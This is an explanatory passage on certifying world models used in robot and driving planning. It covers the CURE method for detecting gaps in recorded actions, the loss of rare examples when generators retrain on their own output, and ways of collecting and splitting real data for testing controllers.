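A world model's training data can also lack recordings of an action in a familiar scene. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina et al., 2026) proposes CURE, a method that checks for such gaps and selects what to record next. The paper studies planning, in which a robot generates a video of each possible action and favours the one with the best predicted outcome. Good decisions therefore depend on the world model ranking the actions correctly.

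They measure the damage from a wrong ranking as regret, the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best available one. It is scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

CURE computes a certificate from the model's typical error in predicting outcomes, ε, and from how well the recordings cover the actions under comparison, which Kim and colleagues call support. If the planner π takes action *a* in scene *x* with probability π(*a* | *x*), and the recorded behaviour took it with probability π<sub>*b*</sub>(*a* | *x*), the weight

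$$\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}$$

is large when the planner relies on an action that the recordings seldom contain. CURE then compares the planner with the simple policy of always taking some fixed action *b*:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \varepsilon\,\|\alpha_b - \alpha_\pi\|.$$

The expectation is the advantage the world model predicts for the planner over *b*. The subtracted term allows for error, and the norm is a root mean square over the recorded clips. CURE accepts the world model if the certificate is above −τ for every *b*, where τ is a small tolerance.

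Take the car approaching the stopped truck, with only two actions, braking and carrying on. The world model predicts that braking scores 0.3 higher, and ε is 0.05. If drivers braked in a share *p* of the recorded clips, the norm is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1p + \tfrac1{1-p}}.$$

When *p* = 99%, the norm is about 10, so the allowance for error is 0.5 and the certificate is −0.2. When *p* = 90%, the norm is 3.3 and the certificate rises to about 0.13. The model predicts the same advantage in both cases, but only the second set of recordings has enough examples of carrying on to support it.

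When the certificate fails for lack of support, CURE calculates how many clips of each action are missing:

$$\text{missing clips} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{n}{kM} - n_b\Big)$$

Here *n* is the number of recorded clips, *k* is the number of possible actions, and *M* is the largest weight that CURE allows. *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is *n* times the estimated probability that the recorded behaviour takes action *b* in the scene. With 10,000 clips, 10 actions and *M* = 20, every action needs 50 clips, so an action that appears in only 10 is 40 short. CURE chooses new actions in proportion to these shortfalls. The real robot carries them out, and the team adds the new clips, retrains the model and recomputes the certificate.

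### What CURE achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated kicked ball, a simulated robot arm, and a robot that pushes blocks across a table, in simulation and on real video. They deliberately made the recordings one-sided, and with the lowest support, only 0.5% of clips departed from a default action.

In the simulated pushing task, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The 22% whose videos scored highest on a standard measure of pixel accuracy had a higher average regret than the rest, 0.49 compared with 0.26, so picture quality could not replace the certificate.

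The next comparison gave each collection rule 300 new clips at the lowest support level.

| Source of the 300 clips | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| Actions with missing support (CURE) | 0.29–0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action that the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| The same behaviour as before | 0.38 |
| Actions about which the model is least certain | 0.38 |
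| Actions sampled from the planner | 0.41 |

Adding 300 clips of the usual behaviour cut regret from 0.73 to 0.38, so most of the gain came from having more data, not from choosing which clips to collect. Collecting the same number of clips for every action did almost as well as CURE because nearly every action lacked data. CURE's advantage was clearer when the budget also had to cover some well-recorded situations. It then reached a regret of 0.13 with 600 clips, while an even split needed 900.

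At the lowest support level, the full method cut average regret across four tasks from 0.69 to 0.39. Without new clips, it cut regret only to 0.60, even though it could still give rare clips more weight in training and generate more videos per decision.

The method leaves an important gap in controller testing because its certificate averages only over recorded scenes. If none of them has a low sun, neither the error nor the support reflects that condition, and the certificate can still pass. The certificate also assumes that nothing outside the clip influenced both the action and the outcome, which is false if, for example, a driver brakes because of a noise behind the car. On the real video, nobody could carry out the actions that the robot had not taken, so a separate model scored them.

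### Why generated images cannot replace recordings

Kim and colleagues note that retraining a generator on its own videos adds no evidence about the real world. Everything the generator produces comes from its training data and random numbers. Ten thousand generated sunsets contain no more information about how the fleet's lens scatters sunlight than the recordings used to train the generator.

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had fewer than five real clips of a truck carrying large trees, from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted a driving world model to those clips, mixed equally with ordinary footage, and generated 500 new ones. Adding these to 50,000 real clips raised the share of tree-carrying trucks that a detector found from 1.0% to 69.7%, without worsening its detection of ordinary objects.

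The evidence about the truck still came from the real clips. The generator placed it on other roads and in other positions, which is useful for training. Cheng and colleagues tested on 99 labelled boxes but do not say whether these showed different trucks from the ones the generator had learned. With so few real clips, the boxes may well have shown the same trucks. If so, the result is weak evidence of performance on another tree-carrying truck, which could look quite different.

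Replacing real images with generated ones over several rounds of training can lose rare conditions that the first generator could produce. Suppose a generator copies proportions perfectly, and a team trains each new version on 10,000 images from the last. If the original data contain one image of a rare condition, the next set has a 37% chance of containing none. After six rounds, the chance that the condition has vanished is about 76%, and it cannot return without new real data.

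The number of rare images a generator produces may stay steady while the images themselves change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators repeatedly on small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one, at 20%. Each round used 128 images, and in one experiment 72 of these were fresh real images and 56 came from the previous generator, with noise added to their latent codes. They used a fixed classifier to count all the bags and also the typical ones, which it classified as bags at least as confidently as the median real bag.

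After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed some T-shirts just over the classifier's boundary, so that they counted as bags, and had pushed typical bags away from the centre of their class. In an average round, the noise raised the share of bags in the recycled images from 21.8% to 24.0% and cut the share of typical bags from 6.5% to 2.8%.

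Without the added noise, typical bags kept 82% of their share. Fresh data also helped. With the noise, 35% of the repeated experiments lost more than half of their typical bags when 72 of the 128 images were real, compared with 8% when 112 were real.

This experiment used one pair of clothing classes with tiny training sets and deliberate noise, so the percentages don't apply to driving models. But the mechanism is a good reason to distrust a count alone. A glare detector could keep finding glare in 0.5% of generated images while the glare drifts from a sun blazing behind a truck to a vaguely bright sky. Comparing the generated images with real photographs of typical glare would reveal that the more severe cases had disappeared.

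### Separate data for the generator and the controller

New glare recordings can improve the generator, the controller or both, but using all of them for both leaves no real examples to reveal what the tests miss. Suppose the sun is well above the truck in all 30 new drives. The retrained generator draws it there, the retrained controller handles it there, and the controller passes the test, although nobody has tested it with the sun directly behind the truck.

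A team with 90 glare drives could instead use 30 for the generator, 30 for the controller and 30 for testing. At the rate used above, collecting those 90 takes 900,000 ordinary drives or 9,000 picked ones. The team should separate the groups by drive, and preferably by place and day, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026) similarly trains a truck-driving model on 229 construction and accident scenarios and tests it on 26 real encounters from other scenarios.

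Changing one network at a time also makes the results easier to interpret. If the team retrains only the generator, the failure rate on generated glare drives should rise from zero towards the true 40%. That rise is good news, because the test has begun to find failures the controller already had. The team can then keep that generator fixed and retrain the controller, which should lower the rate. If the team retrains both at once and sees few failures before and after, it can't tell whether the controller is fixed or the generator still produces harmless glare.

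The controller also needs a fresh test on ordinary drives, since extra images of one runway intersection made TaxiNet worse overall.

Small real test sets allow only modest claims. A controller that passes 26 of 26 independent encounters could still fail on up to 11% of such encounters in the long run. Pushing that limit below 1% takes about 300 examples, all passed. If the condition appears on 1 in 10,000 ordinary drives, collecting that many takes about 3 million drives. If engineers keep retraining the controller until it passes the same 300 examples, they have in effect trained on them, and passing is no longer good evidence of a low failure rate.

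### What targeted collection cannot reach

Low sun is fairly easy to record because it returns every clear evening. Collisions are harder because teams cannot crash into trucks on purpose to collect data. Accident videos provide some examples, and teams can stage others with a dummy in place of a person or a foam vehicle in place of a truck. But staged events differ from natural ones because a dummy on a cart does not hesitate or look up, and a team with one test track records the same road surface and trees in every near miss.

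Collecting events that occur naturally takes a long time. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios, collected over two years, that includes bad weather, road closures and accidents.

Privacy limits what a fleet can keep. Road recordings show faces, number plates and homes, and a trigger in a customer's car also reveals where that customer drives. Blurring faces protects people, but a generator trained on the blurred recordings may learn to draw pedestrians with blurred faces. Confidentiality can also hide gaps in a dataset from outsiders. Xu and colleagues withhold the names of the cities in the Waymo dataset, so its users cannot easily check which climates it covers.

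A trigger for low sun will not find an unfamiliar camera fault, but some triggers do not need a named condition. *CoReVLA* (2025) treats each takeover, when a human takes control from the driving model, as a sign of a situation that the model cannot handle. This can reveal a problem that nobody had listed, but only if the human notices it in time. The human also usually prevents the crash, so most of these recordings show risky scenes that end safely.

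Conditions also change after a controller goes into service. Lenses age, road authorities try new markings, and new kinds of vehicle appear. A team that keeps only triggered recordings would miss many of these changes and would not know how common each condition is, because the triggers distort the proportions. It therefore also needs to keep some randomly chosen drives and have someone check them for new conditions.
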